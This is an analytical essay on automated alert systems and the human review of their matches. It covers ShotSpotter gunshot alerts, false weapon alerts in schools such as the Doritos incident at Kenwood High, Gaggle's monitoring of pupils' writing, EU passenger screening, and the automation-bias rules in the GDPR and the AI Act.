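
### When officers find nothing

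Someone may have fired a gun even when officers find no evidence of it. Revolvers don't eject their casings when fired, and some shooters pick theirs up. Officers may miss a casing in the dark, and an unhurt victim may not want to talk to them.

New York's hit rate in June 2023 was between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was real gunfire. SoundThinking's claim of about 97% accuracy is based on errors that customers reported, so it in effect counts unconfirmed alerts as correct. Some critics count them all as false alarms.

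Some evidence narrows the range a little. Revolvers make up only about 7% of the crime guns that American police trace, so they can't explain most of the unconfirmed alerts. A comparison with emergency calls is more useful, because missing casings and reluctant witnesses affect both. In Kansas City, where "unfounded" meant that police couldn't confirm any gunfire, reports of gunfire in the area with sensors were 15% more likely than emergency calls to be classified as unfounded. Piza (2024), in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, considered false alerts a possible explanation but lacked the data to test it.

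Chicago's records for 2024, up to the end of the service, show which alerts were productive. VerBruggen reports more than 33,000 alerts, about a quarter of them accompanied by a call to 911, the American emergency number. His rounded totals imply these rates:

| Per 1,000 alerts | With a 911 call | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot victims whom officers helped | 18 | 0.3 |
| Guns recovered | 48 | 4 |
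| Arrests | 48 | 4 |
| Shell casings recovered | 3,300 | 240 |

The casings show that at least some of the alerts without a call were real gunfire. But officers answered roughly 3,100 alerts without a call for each victim they helped. They helped eight victims this way in under nine months, and some of them might have died if nobody had come.

These figures support a rule like the one in Columbus, where a call about a victim raises the priority. The evaluation of Durham's pilot similarly suggested giving lower priority to alerts of one or two shots when nobody has called. But if police wait for a call, they lose the benefit of the system's earlier alert.

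The system also misses shootings. In Durham, it detected 26 of 52 serious incidents, while 911 received calls about 50, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*. Missed shootings would matter more if residents stopped calling because they assumed the sensors had detected the shots, which would resemble an omission error by the public. After the sensors were installed, calls about gunfire fell by about 30% in St. Louis and also fell in Kansas City, but did not change in Chicago.

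### People near an alert

Chicago's inspector general could match only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to a recorded police stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts. They patted someone down after 825 of the alerts and recovered a gun after 152, or about one in seven. The true number of stops was higher, because officers often filed them under a different event number.

Officers stopped one man as he walked out from the side of a building where the system had reported a single shot. His location was his main connection to the alert. The officers saw bulges in his pockets and found an open can of alcohol, a pipe and a small amount of crack cocaine. They arrested him for the drugs and did not charge him with anything involving a gun.

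Officers also relied on an area's history of alerts when no new alert had sounded. The inspector general found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert, and examined 72 of them. In ten, officers cited frequent alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. In one of these, officers patted down a pedestrian who had sworn at them as they passed and had something heavy in his pocket. They wrote that the many alerts nearby made them think it could be a gun, but they found no weapon. One of the ten stops led to an arrest.

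The Supreme Court allows officers to consider an area's high crime rate when deciding whether to stop someone, but this can't justify a stop by itself. Using gunshot alerts to measure crime is risky because police rarely learn which alerts were false. A street with many fireworks could gain the same reputation as one with many shootings, and that reputation could then help justify searching people who live there.

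The evaluation in Chicago and Kansas City is more reassuring about individual responses, since Piza reports that alerts and 911 calls led to stops and arrests at similar rates. In most comparisons, this held across racial groups. But if alerts double the number of gunfire reports that police attend, as they did in Chicago, similar rates per report still mean more stops in the areas with sensors.

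Chicago has since agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used alerts as a pretext for stops and searches, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). It will pay another $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors charged with murder based on an alert. Mayor Brandon Johnson blames the system for the death of 13-year-old Adam Toledo. An officer responding to an alert shot him in 2021, less than a second after he had been holding a gun. A 911 caller had reported the same gunfire, so police would probably have gone there anyway.

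### What the head start achieved

The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded the largest evaluation of the system, *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, by Piza, Mohler and Carter. It uses more than 15 years of data to compare areas that had sensors with similar areas that did not.

In Kansas City, alerts arrived an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. According to Piza, that is nearly 12% of the total time taken by the police response, the ambulance response and the journey to hospital. In both cities, officers responding to an alert stopped their cars closer to the reported gunfire, and police recovered more guns. Police also recovered more ballistic evidence in Kansas City, where the researchers had data on it.

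However, police did not solve a larger share of shootings in either city, and the number of people shot did not fall. The Kansas City estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive, ranging from 23% fewer fatal shootings to 30% more. The Chicago estimate is more precise, and VerBruggen reports a range of 0.7 fewer to 2.5 more fatal shootings per district in total.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which had helped the police set up the centres that handled alerts, produced a rival estimate. It compared shootings on either side of police district boundaries and found that victims were about four percentage points less likely to die where the system operated. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites this as 85 lives saved a year, with about a three-in-four probability that the technology saves lives on that scale. That is about seven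 lives a year in each of the 12 districts with sensors, far more than is consistent with the other estimate. The two studies cover different years and use different methods, but a three-in-four probability is weak support for such a large effect. WTTW News notes that Chicago never used alerts to dispatch paramedics, so any lives saved depended on what police did first.

Estimates of how much faster officers respond to alerts than to 911 calls also vary. In New York in June 2023, officers took 3 minutes 50 seconds to arrive after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. South Side Weekly reports that Chicago officers' own records showed a difference of more than two minutes, while a study using GPS data from their cars found a difference of about ten seconds. These comparisons start when police receive the alert or call, so they exclude any time saved because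 an alert arrived sooner than a call.

### The cost to other callers

New York's auditors calculated that officers spent 427 hours on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts in June 2023, even if only one officer responded to each. VerBruggen points out that this is about a minute per officer in a force of 34,000. In Chicago, about 70 alerts a day each occupied three or four officers for around 20 minutes, or some 75 hours of officers' time a day in total.

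Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied how sending police to each gunshot alert affected people who called 911 about other emergencies. Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts received the detection system at different times from 2017 to 2018. The researchers compared changes in response times in those districts with changes elsewhere, adjusting for the type of call, date and hour.

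For urgent calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. In an earlier draft by Topper and Ferrazares, the delays were about one minute to dispatch and two minutes to arrival. Only about 3% of urgent calls led to an arrest in the first place, so the fall is about one lost arrest per 370 calls. The delays were longest on days with fewer officers and at times of day with more alerts, as expected if alerts were keeping officers busy.

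The size of the effect may seem surprising, because a district with the system had about six alerts a day and 73 urgent calls. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) raises a similar doubt about claims that alerts greatly affected response times. But waiting times can rise much faster than workload. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, if *u* is the share of time the server is busy, then

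average wait is proportional to *u* / (1 − *u*).

Suppose officers are busy 60% of the time and alerts add 8% to their work, raising *u* to 64.8%. The ratio *u*/(1 − *u*) rises from 1.5 to 1.84, so the average wait grows by 23%. A real police district is more complicated, and urgent calls are only part of its work, but the example shows that a few extra dispatches could plausibly cause a delay of this size.

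Officers failed to log their arrival for about 45% of calls, so the dispatch figures are more reliable than the arrival figures. Chicago opened its new police technology centres around the same time. The findings held when the researchers adjusted for these centres, but other changes in policing may still have affected the results.

### After Chicago switched the system off

Chicago ended the service in September 2024. In May 2026, Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a before-and-after comparison from the UChicago Justice Project. In the police beats (small patrol areas) that had used the system, officers responded to urgent calls, excluding those about gunshots, 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before.

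SoundThinking raised four main objections. Response times had improved by about two minutes in other beats too, so at most about half of the 4.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. The comparison set spring and summer against autumn and winter, when Chicago has fewer emergencies. The beats without sensors mostly had less crime, so they made a poor control group. Leaving out gunshot calls excluded the cases the system was designed for.

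The project's page also compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which largely deals with the seasonal problem.

| Improvement in urgent response times (minutes) | Beats that had ShotSpotter | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 | 2.04 | 2.18 |
| January to September, 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The difference of 1.26 minutes is a fairer estimate than the headline figure, and it is roughly similar in size to the delay Topper and Ferrazares found when the system was introduced. The difference could still have another cause. Homicides fell by 32% in the beats that had used the system, during a national decline in murder, and less violence may have left officers there with more time for other calls.

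The company also argues that its advantage in timing should have disappeared at once if alerts had been delaying officers, but the gap between the two groups of beats barely moved in September and widened sharply only in December. September is a poor test because the system ran until the 22nd. The small changes in October and November are better evidence for its argument.

Its objection about gunshot calls applies to estimates of ShotSpotter's overall value, which need to include those calls, but not to estimates of the harm to other callers. Vargas told WTTW News that a separate comparison was impossible because police data did not always distinguish alerts from 911 reports of gunfire.

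Vargas also told WTTW News that the system had clearly "wasted officers' time". But in a letter to a city council committee, he acknowledged that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*. He planned to release a causal analysis in August 2026. For now, the study of the system's introduction is stronger evidence than the shutdown study that alerts delayed help for other people.

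In mid-2026 Chicago was still looking for a replacement that could report incidents within 60 seconds and with 95% accuracy. Police records alone can't show whether a system meets the accuracy requirement, because most alerts end with no proof either way. The city would need to decide how to count those alerts, or test the system with sounds from known sources, including gunshots and fireworks.

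## Schools: weapon alerts and reported threats

Police in cities with gunshot sensors usually have to go to every alert. But in Baltimore County, Maryland, where software looks for guns on school cameras, trained staff must check each alert and call the police only if they confirm it. On 20 October 2025, the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed four pupils.

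The school board bought the system, Omnilert Gun Detect, in August 2023 for about $2.7 million. WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reports that three guns had turned up in the county's schools that year. The district had tried metal detectors, but they were hard to staff and cost about $132,000 per entrance, so the money for Omnilert would have covered about 20 entrances.

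On paper, an alert must pass through two human checks. The software searches camera images for people and the objects around them, and Omnilert's staff look at anything that resembles a gun. If they approve the image, it goes to the district's safety staff, who either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

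### The evening at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a lift home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The times below come from the district, except the dispatch time, which comes from the pupils' lawsuit.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent the alert to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a county police officer who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
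| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:21 | Police sent officers to the school (alleged) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told the local newspaper that several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him (The Baltimore Banner, in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). Police detained all four pupils and found no gun.

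The first human check had failed. Omnilert's reviewers thought the image closely resembled a gun, and a company spokesperson said it still looked like one to most people. When police showed Allen the image, he thought it looked like a bag of crisps. The district's reviewers also had a short video, which may have helped them. Omnilert's staff had less reason to be strict, because the company regards missing a real gun as the worst outcome and knew that someone else would check.

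The second check worked, but one correct cancellation is weak evidence of careful review, because so few alerts involve a real threat that a reviewer who cancelled all of them without looking would nearly always be right. According to the lawsuit, however, the reviewers recognised the object as a bag of crisps, which suggests that they did look.

### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. Most had no part in judging the alert. They received a link to a video of a possible gunman and, later, a separate text message saying the alert had been canceled.

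The principal opened the link, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the second message. The principal told investigators that they noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

This resembles the weak form of automation bias, since the cancellation was on the same phone. But the principal had also looked at the video and may have been unsure. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by the technology site Ars Technica, states that the principal told the resource officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon. Many people would call the police in that position, because they would expect an apology to be enough if they were wrong, but might have to live with a death if they ignored a real gun.

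Officers set off in response to a report from a school official that did not show the alert had been cancelled. A member of their department had helped cancel it 17 minutes before they arrived. Cancelling the alert closed the case in Omnilert's software but left the picture on 15 people's phones, and the procedure did not require anyone to check the alert's status before sending armed officers.

The district itself seemed unsure of the rule. Its spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer, then said administrators should work directly with central security staff.

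### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general reported in November 2025 that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The lawsuit describes the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That goes slightly further than the finding, because an alert could correctly identify a gun on a police officer's belt and still need no response. The share of such alerts matters for judging the software, but reviewers have to dismiss both these and the false positives.

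The pupils' lawyer puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. Across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that would be about one per camera every two years. Even at that low rate, nearly all the alerts are wrong because guns in schools are so rare. Twelve a day is about 4,400 a year. If each went to 15 people, the district would be sending out about 66,000 pictures of supposed gunmen a year and relying on every recipient to notice the cancellation.

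The district said it had trained principals and their assistants in person before switching the system on, but it gave investigators no attendance logs, so they couldn't confirm this. According to UA.News, the inspector general found that Kenwood's principal had received no training on Omnilert.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which responds to objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. Investigators concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert. Allen is black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Software that ignores race could still make more mistakes with some people than others, for example if it is worse at distinguishing objects held in dark-skinned hands. A proper test would compare false alert rates across racial groups. Davis also asked whether the principal would have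 contacted police about white pupils. That question concerns selective adherence by people, which can't be judged from a finding about the software or from a single incident.

The inspector general recommended three changes:

- The district should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- School executives and county police should have training on the alert procedure twice a year.

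The first two address what went wrong at Kenwood, because a person who never receives a false alert can't pass it on, and an app could show the cancellation beside the picture. Training seems less promising, because telling Skitka's students to verify helped them little. None of the three would make police check whether staff had cancelled an alert. This matters because the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News's report on the investigation.

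The district accepted the recommendations and said that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

### Who accepted responsibility

In the days after the incident, each organisation defended its role. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, saying the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. Omnilert said the system had "operated as designed" and that its involvement ended when the district marked the event as resolved. The police said they had responded appropriately to the information they had.

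All three statements may be accurate, but an arrangement is badly designed if every part works as intended and officers still point guns at a boy with a snack. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, asked for a review. He later commended the district and police for carrying one out and said they had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes.

Omnilert had changed its position by November 2026, when the four pupils sued. It said in a statement to WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the incident should not have happened and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

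### What the lawsuit alleges

The pupils filed their claim on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal, the head of school safety and police officers. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* gives the most detailed account of the allegations. No court has ruled on them.

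According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. The principal allegedly took a screenshot of Allen holding the bag and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to police. Officers arrived in at least six cars, ordered the four pupils to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them and their belongings. The lawsuit also alleges that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Afterwards, one officer reportedly told the pupils that "AI is not the best", and the principal and the resource officer exchanged messages laughing about the crisps.

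If the 90% rating is real, it could easily mislead a reader into thinking that nine in ten such alerts show a gun. Fewer than 1% of all alerts needed a police response, so the rating is unlikely to measure the chance of a real threat, even if other alerts had much lower ratings.

The pupils' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general says the principal hadn't seen it. The remedy, as well as the blame, depends on which account is right. A clearer message would help if the principal missed the cancellation, but if the principal saw it and still called, the remedy would be a rule about who has the final say.

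### A lockdown over a clarinet

A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, had a false alarm with a different system, ZeroEyes. Its software also scans camera footage for guns, and analysts at the company's monitoring centre are meant to confirm each detection before notifying the school or police. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school went into a "code red" lockdown because a pupil was carrying a clarinet.

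The analysts' review failed in Florida, and Jacobs describes no second check between their approval and the lockdown. Omnilert's reviewers made the same kind of mistake at Kenwood, but the district's staff caught it.

The analysts may have had little information. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, their screens stay blank until the software detects something, and the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, reportedly takes less than five seconds. That leaves hardly any time to identify the object. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the pupil may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the image may have contained little evidence against the alert, and the mistake would not be automation bias in the strict sense.

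Weapon alerts need quick review because a shooting can be over in seconds, but speed helps only if the gun is visible to a camera running the software well before the attacker fires. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing one pupil and wounding another before shooting himself. A two-minute review would have been far too slow. The school had Omnilert, but the software gave no alert because the gun was never visible to a camera running it.

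Schools have little evidence on how often that happens. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they perform in the real world. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That total doesn't show how many of the guns were real or how many alerts were wrong. The Florida district pays $250,000 for its subscription and would not say whether the system had ever stopped a threat.

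### Software that reads what pupils write

Other software, such as Gaggle, scans what pupils write and store on school accounts for signs that they might harm themselves or others. Around 1,500 American school districts use Gaggle, according to New West Record's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. School staff decide how to respond to each alert, unless the law requires a particular response.

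Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework. One pupil said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

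Gaggle wrongly flagged pictures from one photography class as nudity, and the principal's office called the pupils in. The pictures had already been automatically deleted from their school accounts. Pupils with copies on their own devices could show that the software was wrong, but anyone without a copy had lost the best evidence. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, and in mid-2025 a group of current and former pupils sued over what they called unconstitutional surveillance.

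Officials in Lawrence say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even 60 such cases in those ten months would be only 5% of the alerts, but few people would want to give up a system that had found 60 children in that much danger. The system's value also depends heavily on what happens after the other 95% of alerts.

In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to have people examined against their will if they pose a risk to themselves or others. (A later article by Wilkins, in *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests*, describes the 72 children as "arrested or hospitalized", but Lurye's original report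 mentions only hospitalisations.)

Polk's figures don't show how many of the 72 children needed help. Some may be alive because of an alert, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. The rate of one in seven can't be applied to Lawrence, where the software produced more than twice as many alerts in under a year. Polk's safety programme may have received only the more serious alerts.

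### When the law requires a report to police

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting through her school account with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle detected the message, and police arrested her the same morning.

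Her parents say in a lawsuit against the school system that they could not speak to her until the next day and that officers interrogated and strip-searched her. She spent the night in a cell, according to her mother. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

Earlier that year Tennessee had passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Wilkins writes that Florida schools have a similar duty. Without such a law, a staff member who receives an alert can read the rest of the conversation, talk to the pupil, ring the parents or do nothing. Under the law, staff decide only whether the words amount to a threat, and they have little time to find out what the pupil meant because they must report a threat immediately.

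Even that decision carried more risk one way than the other. The girl's message didn't mention a school, so staff could perhaps have argued that the law didn't cover it. But if they were wrong, they would have broken the law and ignored a warning. The district did not respond to Lurye's questions, so its reasoning is unknown.

The duty is a form of mandatory follow-up, but it requires only a report. As Lurye describes the law, it did not require police to arrest the girl or a court to confine her to her home. Officers and judges still had discretion and used it harshly. As at Kenwood, they acted on a report from a school, which may have seemed more serious to them than a software alert.

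A reporting duty also has a much larger effect when software monitors what pupils say. Suppose pupils in a district make 1,000 violent jokes and two real threats in a year.

| Arrangement | Jokes reported | Real threats reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report everything they overhear | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Software finds more, and the school must report all of it | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
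| Software finds the same messages, but the school sets aside 95% of the jokes | 20 | 2 | 9% |

With these invented numbers, combining software with a strict duty to report catches one more real threat but also sends police after 380 more people who were joking. A school with discretion could catch the same threat without the extra reports if it never mistook a threat for a joke.

Legislators have reason to doubt that schools always judge well. The Nashville attacker had a history of violence and threats and had recently been suspended for threatening another pupil with a box cutter. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica raised questions about why the school had let him return. A duty to report protects against schools being too lenient, but it also means treating careless children as suspects.

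Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the Tennessee school had not used the software as intended, which is to find early warning signs and step in before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But once staff decide that a message is a threat the law covers, they must report it to the police.

### The schools' case for monitoring

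Educators told Lurye that monitoring has saved lives. Lightspeed Systems, which sells a rival product, says it helps understaffed schools notice bullying, self-harm, violence or abuse early. A teacher can't read everything pupils write at night, and a child thinking about suicide may type about it before telling anyone.

Some staff value even the false alarms. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. Chele Pierce, a counsellor there, said an alert gave her a chance to meet a pupil she might not have known and build a relationship (Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*). The principal's office called in one pupil over a mildly violent short story. The pupil was glad the school was being careful but thought it "a bit much".

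Pierce's argument is reasonable when a false alarm means a pupil spends ten minutes with a counsellor, but much weaker when it can lead to police involvement or a compulsory psychiatric examination. Monitoring can also expose pupils' private writing, however the school responds to an alert. Gaggle stored screenshots of the writing that set off its alerts, including some about pupils' suicide attempts. Vancouver officials accidentally gave reporters links to the screenshots, not realising that anyone with a link could open them.

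Parents and school boards can rarely weigh these drawbacks against the benefits, because the companies do not disclose their false alert rates. The figures for Lawrence are available because the district recorded how its staff judged each alert and the Associated Press requested the data.

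## European law: a person must check each match

At Kenwood High School, officers acted on an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. European rules on air passengers are meant to prevent this by withholding each match from police until a person has checked it. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking details to a national Passenger Information Unit, whose software compares them with databases and risk criteria. Someone in the unit must then review each match "by non-automated means" and either pass it on or discard it. The directive does not require a supervisor's approval to discard a match.

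### Two kinds of match

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years, describes how the screening works. Airlines send the data 24 to 48 hours before departure, so reviewers have far more time than the analysts who check school weapon alerts. A record can include the route, contact details, payment method, seat and luggage, but some contain only a name and a flight. Passengers supply most of this information, and airlines don't have to verify it.

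A database match means that a passenger resembles someone the authorities are looking for, such as a person listed in the Schengen Information System, Europe's largest shared database of police and border alerts. A criteria match means that the booking fits a pattern seen in earlier crimes, such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash, or a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose. In one case, officials wrote criteria after arresting several drug smugglers, and the criteria led them to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin.

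Database matches are much easier to review than criteria matches. The reviewer checks whether two records describe the same person, and a date of birth is often enough to tell. For a criteria match, the reviewer must decide whether an unusual booking is suspicious. A smuggler and someone visiting a dying parent may both buy a last-minute ticket in cash, and the booking may contain nothing that distinguishes them.

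### Reviewers discard four matches in five

The Commission gives the share of passengers whom the software matched and the share left after review. The other figures follow from these.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers matched | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers left after review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Matches per million passengers | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on per million | 400 | 1,100 |
| Discarded per million | 2,100 | 4,800 |
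| Share of matches discarded | 84% | 81% |

For 2019, the calculation is

share discarded = 1 − (share passed on / share matched) = 1 − 0.11/0.59 ≈ 81%.

If the directive had required police to follow up every match, they would have received 5,900 names per million passengers instead of the 1,100 that reviewers passed on. The share of matches that reviewers discarded hardly changed when the match rate more than doubled, so there is no sign that they coped with the extra work by passing matches on with little scrutiny. At the 2019 rate, a country with 50 million passengers a year would have about 800 matches a day, which would take about 67 hours to review at five minutes each.

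But a high discard rate doesn't show that reviewers judge matches well. One country told the Commission that it discards a large majority of its matches because it can't confirm who the passengers are, often for lack of a date of birth. Its reviewers haven't found that these matches are wrong, and some of the passengers could be wanted people with common names.

Reviewers also discard correct matches. The directive covers only terrorism and listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, while the Schengen database includes people wanted for lesser offences. When the software finds one of these people, the reviewer is supposed to ignore the match. Officials told the Commission that this raised ethical concerns, because police normally have a duty to act when they come across an offence.

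Some countries avoid this problem by searching only the most relevant categories of alert. Suppose one country searches every category, gets 5,900 matches and forwards 1,100, while another searches fewer categories, gets 2,200 matches and forwards the same 1,100. The first country discards 81% of its matches and the second discards 50%, although their reviewers reached the same result.

The matches that reviewers pass on can also be wrong. If one passenger in 10,000 were involved in a relevant crime, there would be 100 such people per million. Even if the software and the reviewers caught all 100, they would make up only 9% of the 1,100 names passed on. The real share is unknown, partly because police in some countries rarely tell the units what came of a match. In one country, authorities thought they had no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases.

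The Commission acknowledges that countries compiled their statistics differently, which makes the statistics unsuitable for rigorous analysis. It relies partly on successful cases that national authorities supplied. These cases show that screening sometimes works, but the authorities had little reason to submit cases in which a reviewer discarded a match by mistake.

### What the Court of Justice required

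Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found that screening every passenger seriously interferes with privacy, but upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly.

The court drew on the Commission's figures and put the share of incorrect matches at "at least five out of six" in both years. That is slightly too high for 2019, when reviewers discarded 81%, and it treats every discarded match as a mistake by the software. Even so, the judges concluded that errors on this scale did not make the system unsuitable, because it had identified some dangerous passengers. They added that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check, and set conditions for that check:

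- Countries must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the screening is discriminatory.
- Reviewers must not pass on a match unless it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion.
- Units must keep records of both the automated processing and the human review, so that others can check whether they were lawful.
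- Authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, give it preference over the software's.

The last condition has limited effect because police should never receive a match that the reviewer has discarded. It could still help when a reviewer passes on a match with reservations, or when an officer learns of the software's result in another way. The latter is possible because most countries second staff from the police or other authorities to their units.

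Records would let an auditor check whether a reviewer had thought about a match or decided automatically. However, the court also ruled that countries can't keep every passenger's data for five years. After six months they may keep it only if something points to a risk, which would usually exclude people whose matches reviewers discarded. This limit protects millions of innocent travellers, but if a passenger whose match was discarded turned out to be a trafficker a year later, the booking that could reveal the reviewer's mistake might be gone.

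The judges also barred units from using self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. They reasoned that people might be unable to tell why such a system had produced a match, which could make the individual review pointless. This restriction probably helps reviewers more than an instruction to be careful, because they can't test the reason for a match unless they know what it is. But understanding the criteria isn't enough if the booking contains no evidence for or against the match.

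Asking reviewers to detect discrimination is less realistic. Suppose a criterion matches 2% of passengers on a route used mainly by one ethnic minority and 0.2% elsewhere. Each match fits the criterion, so a reviewer looking at one booking sees nothing wrong. The pattern appears only in the totals, and may not be visible even there because units' systems block or delete data on ethnicity. The court also relies on data protection officers and national supervisory authorities, who are better placed to look for such patterns but may also lack data on ethnicity.

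Reviewers must also check that the crime has at least an indirect link with air travel, according to paragraphs of the judgment reproduced in *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). Reviewers who apply this condition properly should discard more matches than before, even if neither they nor the software has become any better or worse.

Critics thought the court was too lenient. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the court accepted error-prone suspicion of travellers as long as somebody reviews it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges did not say how many false positives would make such a system disproportionate. Without a limit, a unit could defend almost any error rate by pointing to its reviewers. Countries have also needed time to adapt. The board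 of European data protection authorities issued its second statement on the necessary changes almost three years after the judgment (EDPB, 2025).

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests.

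In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

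The GDPR doesn't govern passenger units' own screening, which is subject to a similar ban in the directive. But the reasoning is relevant to human review in general, because it makes the reviewer's actual influence matter more than their presence. It is hard to decide how much reliance is too much. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could reflect automation bias, good recommendations or both.

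### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

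Awareness alone is a weak remedy. Explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced only their commission errors. A provider could comply with this part of the article by adding a warning and a training module, but these would do little to help a reviewer who has two minutes per case.

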